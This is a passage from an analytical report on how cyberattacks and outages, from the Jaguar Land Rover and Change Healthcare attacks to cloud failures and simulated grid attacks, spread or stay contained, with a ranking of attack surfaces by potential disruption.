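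The Centre based its estimate on public data and industry interviews and had no confirmed operational data from JLR. It assumed that production would recover steadily from 8 October and return to full production in early January 2026. But The Independent's *JLR suffers further losses after lengthy cyber attack impact* (2026) reports that production was normal by mid-November. At the Centre's figure of £108 million lost per week of stopped production, the faster recovery would reduce JLR's loss by roughly £400 million. Its suppliers would also have lost less. If the other assumptions were right, the true total could be below the published range.

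JLR had booked nearly £260 million in direct costs from the cyber attack by the end of 2025, according to Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack* (2026). Its revenue fell 39% in the last quarter of the year, but US tariffs, weak demand in China and the end of older Jaguar models also contributed to the fall.

The harm to suppliers was clearer here than in the NotPetya study. JLR had nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more further down the chain. Some cut pay or dismissed workers, and at least one took out a loan with a personal guarantee. The most likely reason is that JLR's suppliers depended more heavily on a single customer. A company that makes a door panel for one car model may have no other customer, while a company that sells office supplies to Maersk has many. When JLR (2025) announced the restart on 7 October, it also introduced financing to pay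 suppliers early. The Centre's estimate assumes that such help keeps the key suppliers solvent. If several had gone bankrupt, JLR might have been unable to build cars even with working computers.

The attackers may not have wanted money. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites five unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who blame a Russian hacking group. The attackers made no ransom demand, and investigators have not determined whether the Kremlin ordered or approved the attack. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that experts saw signs of state backing in the attack's timing and its new type of ransomware. This evidence weakens the argument that attackers will limit the damage because general ruin is hard to profit from. Even so, the attack's cost of £1.9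 billion is less than 0.1% of Britain's annual output. The attack caused wide disruption in the sense defined earlier, but nothing close to global disruption.

### Check-in software at European airports

While JLR's factories were shut down, another attack hit software that airlines share for check-in, boarding and baggage tracking. Collins Aerospace discovered ransomware in the software, called MUSE, on 19 September 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Collins's parent company, RTX, confirmed this in a regulatory filing, and the German broadcaster DW reported the same finding from the EU's cybersecurity agency. About 300 airlines at 100 airports use MUSE, according to Virginia Business' *RTX subsidiary hit by major cyberattack*.

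The disruption was much narrower than that reach suggests. MCAC's *Flight delays continue across Europe after weekend cyber-attack* (2025) reported that Collins was working with four affected airports on the Monday, three days later. RTX said that MUSE ran on customer-specific networks, which may have stopped the ransomware from reaching every airport that used the software.

Brussels had the most trouble. By the airport's count, 25 of 234 departures were cancelled on Saturday and 50 of 257 flights on Sunday, according to *Καθυστερήσεις πτήσεων και τη Δευτέρα στα αεροδρόμια της Ευρώπης*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr. DW reported that half of all Sunday flights were cancelled, perhaps because 50 flights was misread as 50%. On Monday the airport cancelled 60 of about 550 arrivals and departures, according to Reporter.gr's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση πίσω από το blackout στα αεροδρόμια της Ευρώπης*.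 *Disruptions Continue at BER Due to Cyberattack on Baggage System* (Adams, 2025) reported that Berlin was still checking in most passengers by hand on 24 September.

Disruption was much smaller where a substitute system was ready. Münster/Osnabrück airport in Germany switched to its own computer system in about half an hour, and no passengers were affected, according to Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Caos en aeropuertos europeos* (2025). Larger airports had to write boarding passes by hand or check passengers in on iPads. Some passengers who had checked in online and had no luggage noticed little disruption.

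Accidents can do more damage than this attack did. CNA's *'Software issue' caused UK flight chaos this month* (2026) reported that a software fault led to more than 2,000 cancellations at major UK airports in September 2026, compared with 135 in Brussels over the three days. An attacker who deliberately caused the same fault would presumably do as much harm, but finding such a fault in advance might be difficult.

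The market for airport software may also become more concentrated. Comoglio (2026), in *SITA to Acquire Collins Aerospace Airport Solutions from RTX*, reports that the aviation technology company SITA has agreed to buy the business that owns MUSE and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. If SITA then moved more airports onto one shared system, a single attack could stop all of them, but the change of owner would matter little if SITA kept separate networks for each airport.

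### Misleading a dispatch or routing program

An attacker could also leave a logistics system running and make it send vehicles or goods to the wrong place. For example, a taxi company might use a program that assigns the nearest free car to each order. If someone uses fake accounts to order 100 cars to the same street and each driver loses 40 minutes, the company loses about 67 hours of driving time. If the company has 2,000 cars and an attacker disables the program for three hours, it loses up to 6,000 hours. It would take about 9,000 false orders to do as much harm, and drivers who found no passengers would soon report the problem.

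This comparison leaves out the effect on other traffic. A hundred taxis in one narrow street could block buses, ambulances and delivery vans. False orders may therefore disrupt a chosen place effectively, even if they are a poor way to stop a whole fleet.

False positions could mislead shipping in a similar way. Ships broadcast their position by radio, and a port's planning program might use these signals to predict when each ship will arrive. If a ship was travelling at 16 knots and a false signal placed it 200 nautical miles too far from port, the program would predict its arrival 12.5 hours too late. The program might then give the ship's berth to another vessel, and the ship would have to wait. A radio call to the crew could correct the mistake. If many positions were wrong, planners would probably stop trusting the signals and direct traffic by slower means, so large-scale deception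 would have much the same effect as a shutdown.

Sending false satellite signals to a ship could be more dangerous. If the signals led a large vessel aground in a narrow channel, it would remain there after they stopped, and repairing software would not free it. This is the most plausible way for a small deception to cause a long delay in trade, but the crew would have to miss the error and the ship would have to run aground where other ships must pass.

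Online freight marketplaces match goods with hauliers, so a thief who takes over a genuine haulier's account could accept a load and drive away with it. The thief needs the marketplace to keep working and wants to avoid attention, so wider disruption is unlikely. Repeated thefts might still slow trade if senders began to check every haulier by phone.

NotPetya, the JLR attack and the Collins attack did their main damage by making systems unusable, even though NotPetya first entered through a program its victims trusted. A disabled system affects everyone who depends on it, while a false order or position usually affects one vehicle. The people who meet that vehicle can also see something is wrong.

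The difference is probably smaller than the record suggests, because a five-week factory closure makes the news while a misdirected lorry looks like an ordinary mistake. But a deception small enough to pass for a mistake is unlikely to disrupt trade between several countries. To disrupt trade that widely, a deception would have to block a shared route or make people distrust data that many companies use.

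## What happens when administrative systems are attacked

Administrative systems authorise medical treatments, confirm identities, register owners and make payments. When one of them stops, the activities that depend on it often stop too, even if everything else they need is in place. A hospital may have a surgeon and a patient ready but have to delay the operation because the insurer hasn't confirmed that it will pay. A house sale has to wait if the notary can't check who owns the house.

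A missing approval is easier to work around than a missing gearbox, because officials can temporarily pay people before carrying out the usual checks, at the risk of paying the wrong people.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare runs the largest US clearinghouse for medical claims, a service that passes bills from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers and returns the insurers' answers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) cites an estimate by UnitedHealth Group that half of all US medical claims passed through the clearinghouse. The department was trying to stop UnitedHealth, which owns the country's largest health insurer, from buying Change, but UnitedHealth later completed the purchase. The department objected on competition grounds, but it also noted that insurers could not avoid the clearinghouse by choosing another supplier, because so many doctors and hospitals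 used it.

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, testified that criminals used stolen login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). They copied data and, nine days later, encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth immediately disconnected Change's data centres. Witty said that the malware never spread beyond Change, but the disconnection also cut off hospitals and pharmacies whose own computers still worked.

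The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in the third week of the disruption. Of these, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays while patients waited for insurers' approval. Two-thirds found it difficult to switch to another clearinghouse. Cash-flow problems affected 82%, and just over a third of that group, or about 27% of all the hospitals surveyed, said the attack affected more than half of their revenue. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply, so the true shares were probably lower.

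Doctors' practices had smaller cash reserves. The American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024) reports an informal survey of over 1,400 people, mostly from practices with ten or fewer doctors. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 80% had lost revenue from unpaid claims, 55% had covered practice expenses with personal funds and 31% had been unable to pay their staff. Only 15% had reduced their office hours, so the owners' savings probably protected many patients from disruption.

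It is less clear how quickly pharmacies recovered. Witty said that 99% of them could process claims by 7 March, about two weeks after the attack. But in a later survey by the American Medical Association, a quarter of respondents said patients still had difficulty getting prescriptions filled, and Medtrade reported complaints from independent pharmacists that the disruption had continued for months. Both accounts could be true, because a pharmacy may be able to submit a claim while a patient still can't use the scheme that helps pay their share of the price.

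Witty told senators on 1 May that medical claims were flowing at near normal levels nationwide, partly because many providers had moved to Change's competitors. TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack* (2024) reported that Change took about nine months to restore the clearinghouse, and that some other systems were still down. The health system recovered much faster than the company did, which fits the containment view.

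Emergency funding helped providers cope while payments were delayed. UnitedHealth lent them $8.5 billion, of which they had repaid $3.2 billion by the time the clearinghouse was restored, according to *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse* (Becker's Hospital Review). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, advanced about $3.3 billion more. It had recovered over 96% of this by mid-June (CMS, 2024), which suggests that most of the missing Medicare income was delayed rather than lost.

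However, the Medicare advances went only to those who applied, and many badly affected hospitals did not get them. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) summarises research on nearly 4,400 hospitals, of which only 11% applied for and received an advance. Their Medicare income had fallen by an average of 66% in the first six weeks, compared with a year earlier. More than 300 other hospitals, more often rural and independent, had similar or worse losses and received nothing. Most recipients got more than they had lost. Applicants had to attest that the attack had disrupted their claims, which made the scheme fast but not very precise.

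### Costa Rica's taxes and customs

An attack on administrative systems can deprive a government of income as well as delay other people's. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti disabled Costa Rica's online tax system, ATV, and its customs system, TICA, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. Attackers targeted 27 public institutions in all. MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack* (2022) reported that the treasury had no network service from 18 April and had to work by hand.

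Rodrigo Chaves declared a state of emergency for the entire public sector on 8 May 2022, the day he became president of Costa Rica. The decree, *Decreto Nº 43542-MP-MICITT* (La Gaceta, 2022), cites a 2006 law on emergencies of natural or human origin, so the government treated the attack much as it might treat a flood or an industrial accident.

The losses are uncertain. *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*, by the security consultancy ASERO, cites a trade chamber's estimate of over $125 million in the first two days and $30 million for each day after that, and says the tax and customs systems took almost two months to restart. At the chamber's rate, eight weeks would have cost about $1.7 billion. *conti attacks Ministerio de Hacienda*, by Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, puts the daily loss at $38 million.

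Neither source defines what it counts as a loss. A shipment that clears customs a week late usually keeps most of its value, so a figure based on the value of delayed goods would be far too high. The daily loss should also have fallen as officials and traders got used to working by hand. The estimated daily loss for the first two days is twice the later rate, but such rough numbers are weak evidence of a trend.

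### Ukraine's state registers

On 19 December 2024, an attack stopped registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which manages around 60 state databases. The Security Service of Ukraine said its main suspect was a hacker group belonging to Russian military intelligence.

One of the suspended registers records who owns land and buildings. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) explains that without it nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on property, so most such deals had to wait. The registers also supply data electronically to other public bodies, including the tax service, the pension fund and the border guard. According to 112.ua, the ministry still had to restore these exchanges. These bodies could therefore lack information they needed even if their own computers were free of malware.

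Officials promised on the first day to restore the registers within two weeks, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025). Three registers that notaries use for wills, inheritance and powers of attorney returned after 11 days, but the last critical ones did not return until 20 January, 32 days after the attack.

Notaries could continue some work during the outage. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack* reports that they then had five working days to record this work. Delayed recording works for a will, which rarely matters within the month, but is much riskier for a house, because a dishonest owner could sell it to two buyers before either sale appeared in the register.

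The ministry said that it had lost no data. Secret alterations might have done more lasting harm than the outage. If an attacker changed the owner of 500 properties in a register of ten million, only one entry in 20,000 would be false, but every buyer and mortgage lender would have reason to doubt the register until investigators had found all the false entries. As with a bank's altered records, a backup would not show which recent changes were genuine.

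### Forged certificates at DigiNotar

Doubt of this kind put the Dutch company DigiNotar out of business in 2011. DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that issues digital certificates to prove websites' identities. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks that a trusted authority has signed the site's certificate. If an intruder can make such an authority sign a false certificate, an impostor's website passes the same check.

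An intruder at DigiNotar issued false certificates from 10 July 2011. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that investigators found 531 of them. Someone used one to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of users in Iran. The victims' connections came from 298,140 internet addresses, but the number of people is uncertain because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

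Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the break-in at DigiNotar, says in its *Interim Report* that the false Google certificate became public knowledge on 29 August, 50 days after the first forgery. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately to its customers or the authorities.

DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services, and the intruder had compromised the server that produced them. The government took control of the company and, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*, warned residents that they could no longer trust the country's digital identity system. It then stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, including the genuine ones, so its own services had to get replacements elsewhere. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

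The known eavesdropping took place in Iran, but much of the administrative disruption was in the Netherlands and resulted from the response to the attack. The Dutch government had little choice, because it could not be sure that investigators had found every forgery.

### False claims and the checks that follow

Most people who deceive an administrative system want it to keep working. Benefit fraudsters, like the thieves who sent false payment instructions at Bangladesh Bank, depend on the system to pay out. Losses can therefore be very large even if the system is never interrupted. *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimates that fraud in unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or about 11–15% of all benefits paid. By May 2023, states had recovered only $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments.

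Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports that the Labor Department considered the estimate probably too high and the sampling method behind it poor. Half the lower estimate would still be several times the $7.3 billion that Crosignani and colleagues attributed to NotPetya's effect on its victims' customers. But the benefit offices kept paying, so the fraud was a huge theft and not a disruption in the terms used earlier.

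Fraud can still obstruct honest applicants, because authorities respond with stricter checks. In US student aid, fraudsters apply under stolen identities as "ghost students". The U.S. Department of Education (2025) says stronger controls, including identity checks for some first-time applicants, stopped $1 billion of attempted theft in 2025. It attributes some of the attempts to international fraud rings and AI bots posing as students. The true figure may be lower, because the department has an interest in reporting a large one and could have mistaken honest applicants who gave up at the identity check for fraudsters.

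In April 2026 the Education Department began automatically screening every student aid application as it arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026) reports that applicants the software rates as high-risk must show government identification and pass a live camera check. According to ScamWatchHQ (2026), an unsigned website, colleges need not act on a rejected application unless a genuine student contacts them. If so, genuine students who are rejected have to contact the college themselves, though they may not know that anything is wrong.

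Even accurate fraud-detection software can flag more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose 20,000 of a million student aid applications are fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of these and 2% of the genuine ones. It then flags 18,000 fraudsters and 19,600 honest students. If one in ten of those students gives up, nearly 2,000 people lose aid they were entitled to.

Someone who wanted disruption could send false claims just to provoke stricter checks. The claims would not need to succeed, and each one that reached staff would take time away from an honest applicant. The damage would still be slow and mostly limited to one programme, and officials could relax the checks if they realised what was happening.

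### Why the damage has stayed national

Administrative systems mostly serve one country because their authority comes from that country's law. A Ukrainian land register can't approve a sale in Poland, and Change Healthcare handled claims for US insurers. An attack on either doesn't affect similar systems abroad. National governments can also order remedies that a private company could not, such as advances of public money or extra time for registering notaries' documents.

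Customs failures affect other countries more because every import is another country's export. Costa Rica's trading partners presumably had some delays too, but the country's share of world trade is small. If the customs system of a country with one of the world's busiest ports failed for two months, factories abroad could run out of parts, and emergency loans would not replace the missing parts.

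Administrative software can also carry malware abroad, as the Ukrainian tax program M.E.Doc did with NotPetya. The malware spread beyond the tax office's jurisdiction through the internal networks of foreign companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries. In the attack on Change Healthcare, by contrast, UnitedHealth kept the malware inside Change's systems, although half of US medical claims depended on them.

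These cases give the conditional view mixed support. Ukraine had been at war for years when its registers stopped, yet the disruption ended within five weeks. But war is a different kind of weakness from a shortage of cash, and when Change was attacked, UnitedHealth and the US government could both lend billions. If neither had been able to, small practices that were already short of money would have been in much more trouble.

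Certificate authorities are the clearest example of an identity service that could spread disruption across borders, because browsers everywhere may accept the same authority's signature. DigiNotar's failure mainly burdened one government. If browser makers had to stop trusting an authority that served millions of websites, then shops, banks and public offices in many countries would need new certificates at once. If browser makers waited, impostors could keep intercepting traffic. Companies in many countries also use shared sign-in services to identify their staff, and if one failed, employees could be locked out of working systems everywhere at the same time. Replacing a certificate takes far less time than rebuilding a clearinghouse, so the disruption might be worldwide but short, unless the attacker also disabled the services that issue replacements.

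## Which attack surfaces matter most

DigiNotar and the accounting program that spread NotPetya were both little known abroad, but NotPetya did far more damage internationally than the DigiNotar breach. A target's fame is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do through it.

### Five criteria

An attack could do more harm if many organisations depend on the surface it targets, if its effects arrive faster than people can respond, if people can't reverse those effects, or if no substitutes exist. It is less likely to succeed if access is hard to gain.

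A rough measure of the disruption is

N × T × u

where N is the number of organisations that depend on the surface, T is how long the trouble lasts, and u is the share of their work that they can't do in another way. For Maersk after NotPetya, T × u was about two days of normal business. Because the three numbers multiply, a high value of one can't make up for another that is close to zero. A false headline may reach thousands of trading firms, but if prices recover in ten minutes, the total stays small.

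The table applies the criteria to seven attack surfaces. The entries are rough judgements, mostly drawn from the cases described earlier.

| Attack surface | Who depends on it | Speed | Can people reverse the effects? | Substitutes | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order flow | Traders in one market and in markets linked to it | Seconds to minutes | Prices often recover within the hour | Other exchanges, unless they fall too | Easy with a trading account | Events (Timber Hill, Sarao) and models |
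| News and data feeds | Many trading firms at once | Seconds | Yes, once someone refutes the report | Other news and price sources | Fairly easy for a false post, hard for a broker's feed | Events for false news, models for altered prices |
| Oracles | Users of one or more crypto programs | Minutes | Only if someone freezes or replaces the money | Other price sources, if the program reads them | Sometimes easy, especially for little-traded tokens | Events (Mango Markets, Ostium) |
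| Payment and clearing services | Most banks in a country | Hours | Yes, if the records are intact | Manual payments, central bank loans | Hard | One event at a small supplier, models for the largest banks |
| Logistics software | Shippers, factories and shops in many countries | Hours to days | Slowly, because of backlogs | Few at short notice | Moderate, often through a supplier | Events (NotPetya, JLR) |
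| Registers and identity services | Usually one country | Minutes for sign-in, days for registers | Yes for outages, with difficulty for secret changes | Provisional payments, late registration | Moderate | Events (Change Healthcare, Ukraine), but secret changes to registers are hypothetical |
| Shared software and cloud suppliers | Thousands of organisations in many countries | Minutes | Often within a day, much later if data are destroyed | Few at short notice | Hard at large cloud companies, easier at small software makers | Events, mostly accidents |

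Shared software and cloud suppliers matter most because they have the widest reach and few substitutes. Payment and clearing services come second, since they usually serve only one country but almost every business there needs them. Even a data centre that few customers have heard of can matter. Kommersant's *Масштабные технические сбои в мире осенью 2026 года* reports that a technical failure at a Japanese data centre on 6 November 2026 hit 128 financial institutions with 3,430 branches. Cash machines, transfers and online banking stopped for several hours.

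Logistics software ranks third and has the best evidence from real attacks. Registers and identity services rank fourth. News feeds and order flow are easier to attack, but the effects have usually been brief. Oracles rank last because losses from attacks on them have stayed mostly within crypto. The top two rankings are less certain than the rest because they rely heavily on evidence from accidents and simulations.

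The rows also overlap, because attackers can use a weak surface to reach a more important one. NotPetya's makers, for example, used shared accounting software to reach companies that then had to stop moving goods.

### What accidents at shared suppliers have done

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and databases to other companies, many of which cannot quickly replace it. Its outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automatic system that maintains the internet addresses of a database service. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at the same time. The slower copy overwrote a new list with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old list as out of date. That left no addresses, so other software could no longer find the database.

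Engineers restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted fourteen and a half. Another AWS program has to renew its connection to every physical server every few minutes, and it couldn't do so during the fault. Afterwards it had so many connections to renew that the attempts expired before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers broke this loop by limiting new requests and restarting machines. Other systems then had backlogs to clear.

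The outage also caused some problems in other parts of the world, because certain sign-in functions there relied on systems in Virginia. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* reports that Downdetector, a website where people report faulty services, received over 17 million reports covering 3,500 organisations.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. A change to a database doubled the size of a file used to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019.

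The largest outage of 2026 was Microsoft's, which disabled email and other office software on 12–13 November. Downdetector received 7.8 million reports, the most since the AWS outage (Gioino, 2026, *The whole internet screams at once*). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists three causes given by Microsoft: a recent update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and reduced capacity from an unrelated problem. According to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*, the outage prevented British police from receiving online crime reports and halted a European bond repurchase.

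| Outage | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Over 17 million user reports, 3,500 organisations | 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Most of the company's main traffic | About 3 hours, under 6 for full recovery |
| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | 38 services, with effects on banks, courts and hospitals | About 6 hours |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | 7.8 million user reports, over 70 countries | Almost 24 hours |

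The London outage began with a damaged power cable. Emergency generators should have taken over, but a fault in their controls prevented it. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the failure of this one site disrupted card payments and transfers at the financial company Revolut across Europe. A planned backup may therefore provide little protection during an actual outage.

Costs are much less certain than durations. Neither AWS nor Cloudflare gave a figure for its customers' losses. For the Microsoft outage, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300–500 million, according to Financial Express. Total losses were probably higher, since insurance rarely covers everything. Even ten times the upper estimate would be less than 0.01% of a year's world output.

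Survey averages can make outages look far more expensive. Haranas cites an average of $1.85 million per hour for a serious outage at one business. Applying that average to 3,500 organisations for 14.5 hours would put the cost of the AWS outage at $94 billion, which is hard to believe because many of those organisations are small or lost only part of their service.

How long a disruption lasts may matter more than the wide reach of these outages suggests. If the AWS outage completely stopped all 3,500 organisations, it caused about 2,100 organisation-days of disruption. The attack on JLR affected over 5,000 organisations, and five weeks of disruption at each would be 175,000 organisation-days. Both figures are crude, since many of JLR's suppliers lost only part of their business and Downdetector misses organisations whose users didn't complain. But the AWS figure would have to be about 80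 times as large to match the JLR figure.

Common dependencies also fail often without causing global disruption. Gioino reports that Downdetector records slightly more than one large outage a week, defined as over 50,000 US reports about one company in a day, and that outages have become rarer since about 2022. A tracker run by the company Control Plane suggests that they are becoming more common. Financial Express reports that Control Plane counted 62 major incidents at four cloud companies since January 2020, including 18 between January and 10 November 2026, compared with about seven a year before 2026. The trackers measure different things, and Control Plane may have missed more of the older incidents, so the trend is unclear.

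In November 2026, Microsoft, the US air traffic system, the bank Chase and Apple all had failures within six days. Such a cluster is a harder test of the containment view than a single outage, and it supports that view for accidents. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps several systems down at the same time.

### Why an attacker might do more or less

When a supplier causes an outage by accident, its systems already have the access that an attacker would have to gain. Cloudflare's own system sent the faulty file to every machine, and the machines accepted it because it came from a trusted source. An outsider would have to break in, learn how the file worked and stay hidden, which is the difficulty Maschmeyer describes. The AWS fault also required unusual timing between two internal programs, which an outsider might not be able to arrange. Neither company knew about its weakness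 beforehand, so an attacker would probably struggle to find it too.

However, engineers at both companies controlled their systems throughout the repair. Cloudflare ended the main failure by restoring an earlier version of the file. An intruder could delete such copies, lock out the staff or repeat the attack after each repair. An outage of a few hours would then last days. The intruder could also wait to attack until a busy shopping week or a banking crisis.

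Confusion can add further delay. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and because the company's status page went down at the same time. That page ran on unrelated systems and had failed by coincidence. An attacker could deliberately cause a similar failure to mislead the people making repairs.

Deliberate physical damage can last much longer than an accidental outage. In March 2026, during a war involving Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Control Plane still listed both regions as disrupted on 10 November, more than eight months later, and Financial Express reports that some data stored only there could not be recovered. The damage was not global, because customers could move work to data centres elsewhere. Malicious software can also destroy data. Maersk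 had to reinstall its computers after NotPetya, whereas Cloudflare could fix its accidental outage by correcting one file and distributing it centrally.

An attack on shared technology can also cause far less than a general breakdown. Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* describes reported attacks in October on refrigeration controls at about 700 French supermarkets. Several competing chains had equipment problems and lost food, which suggests they used a common product or supplier. The attacks spoiled food in many places at once, but shops can replace it.

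### Why two coupled networks can collapse abruptly

Cloud companies need electricity, and electricity companies need computers and communications. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) shows why such mutual dependence could be dangerous. A later paper with the same title (2010) gives an example in which one failed power station disables servers. The power stations that rely on those servers then shut down, and the blackout spreads to more than half of the system.

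The model has two networks with the same number of points, called nodes. Links within each network are random, with an average of k per node. Each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and both are connected to the main cluster of their own networks. Nodes are then removed at random, leaving a share p.

For one network on its own, the share P that still works satisfies

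P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

For the coupled pair, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a remaining node has at least one link to the working cluster. In the coupled pair, the node's partner also needs such a link, so the chance is squared. The results below are for four links per node.

| Nodes removed | Still working, single network | Still working, each coupled network |
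|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes are removed. The coupled networks look damaged but usable after losing 38% of their nodes, and removing one more percentage point destroys them. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between continuous and abrupt breakdown.

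The jump occurs because a node in the coupled pair works only if both it and its partner have a link to working nodes, which squares a small probability. Suppose only 1% of nodes still work. In the single network, a remaining node has about a 4% chance of a link to them, which is enough to sustain a small cluster if more than a quarter of all nodes remain. In the coupled pair, the chance that both partners have such a link is about 0.16%, which is too low to sustain a cluster of 1%, so the cluster shrinks until nothing works.

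A pair of interdependent networks collapses when p, the fraction of nodes left after an attack, falls below 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node. The threshold for a single network is 1/k. If k is 2.5, removing 2% of nodes is enough. This is weak support for the cascade view, because such a pair is already fragile, with only about 62% of its nodes working before any are removed.

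The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, every node fails as soon as its partner does, with no battery, manual method or second supplier to keep it running. If some nodes needed no partner, small clusters of them could survive and the collapse should be less abrupt. Any group of nodes cut off from the main cluster also fails in the model, even if it contains both power stations and customers. Nodes are also paired at random, so a well-connected node may depend on a partner with a single link. This is why networks with a few very well-connected nodes, which withstand random failures well on their own, become more vulnerable when coupled.

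The model also leaves out repairs. Just past the threshold, the number of rounds a collapse takes is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount by which the attack exceeds the threshold, so reducing that amount to a hundredth makes the collapse take ten times as many rounds. If each round took minutes, engineers might have time to intervene. But the model doesn't specify how long a round takes, and it removes nodes at random, while an attacker could choose the most damaging ones.

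### Hijacked appliances and the electricity grid

Engineers can simulate a power grid in far more detail than an economy, which makes electricity a good test of these ideas. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When demand suddenly rises, the grid's frequency drops below its normal level (60 hertz in North America), and generators have to produce more. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can make the shortage worse.

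*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) proposed that an attacker could disrupt a power grid through internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters. Someone who controlled hundreds of thousands of them could switch them on together without breaking into a power company. In the paper's simulations, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in a simplified model of the western North American grid. In a model of the Polish grid, a 1% rise, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, led to 263 line failures and affected 86% of demand. The paper also found that such attacks could raise the grid's operating costs even without causing a blackout, presumably because operators would need more expensive reserve power.

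Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that this work had left out important protections. One automatically cuts power to selected customers, but not to places such as hospitals, before generators start to disconnect. The earlier simulations also removed a power line as soon as it was overloaded, although real lines can tolerate an overload for a while. Huang and colleagues included these details in a model of a large North American regional grid with over 5,000 connection points.

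| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | About 822,000 | Slight drop in frequency, no protection needed |
| 10% rise | Over 8 million | Automatic cut of 5% of demand, no cascade |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Larger cuts, and parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
| 30% fall | About 24 million, already running | Generators supplying 25% of output disconnect, frequency returns to near 60 hertz |

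The 1% result is particularly convincing because grids must keep working after losing any one major component. Texas keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model did not meet the single-component requirement even before the attack.

The larger attacks also need an implausible number of devices. Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, had more than 600,000. The 10% attack would need more than 13 times as many, all of them powerful appliances in one region.

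In another test, the attackers first raised demand and then reduced it sharply, to make the automatic cuts overshoot. The frequency rose to 61.7 hertz, just below the 61.8 at which generators disconnect immediately. Under the study's settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds at 61.6 hertz or more. The attack could therefore have disconnected some generators if the frequency had stayed that high, though losing them would have helped to bring it down.

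Repeating the attack could use up the automatic cuts, which cover 25% of demand. This would take at least five rounds at 5% each, and every cut would also disconnect some of the appliances the attacker controls. *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks*, a follow-up by Soltan and colleagues, adds a way to choose generator settings in advance so that such an attack would not immediately overload any lines.

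Huang and colleagues assume that the hijacked appliances are spread evenly across the grid and that the modelled protections work. An attack concentrated in one city might overload nearby lines more easily. They note that some past blackouts began when a misconfigured protection device failed to act, and the grid lost two components instead of one. Their results support containment in a well-run grid, but are weaker evidence against the conditional view in a grid with hidden faults. The results also contradict one assumption of the coupled-network model, since parts of a divided grid can keep supplying their customers.

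Huang and colleagues describe how intruders entered the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors in December 2015 and disconnected 30 substations for three hours, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The outage was local and short, but the intruders did not need to hijack any appliances, so a distributor's control systems seem a more practical target than its customers' air conditioners.

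## What AI agents change

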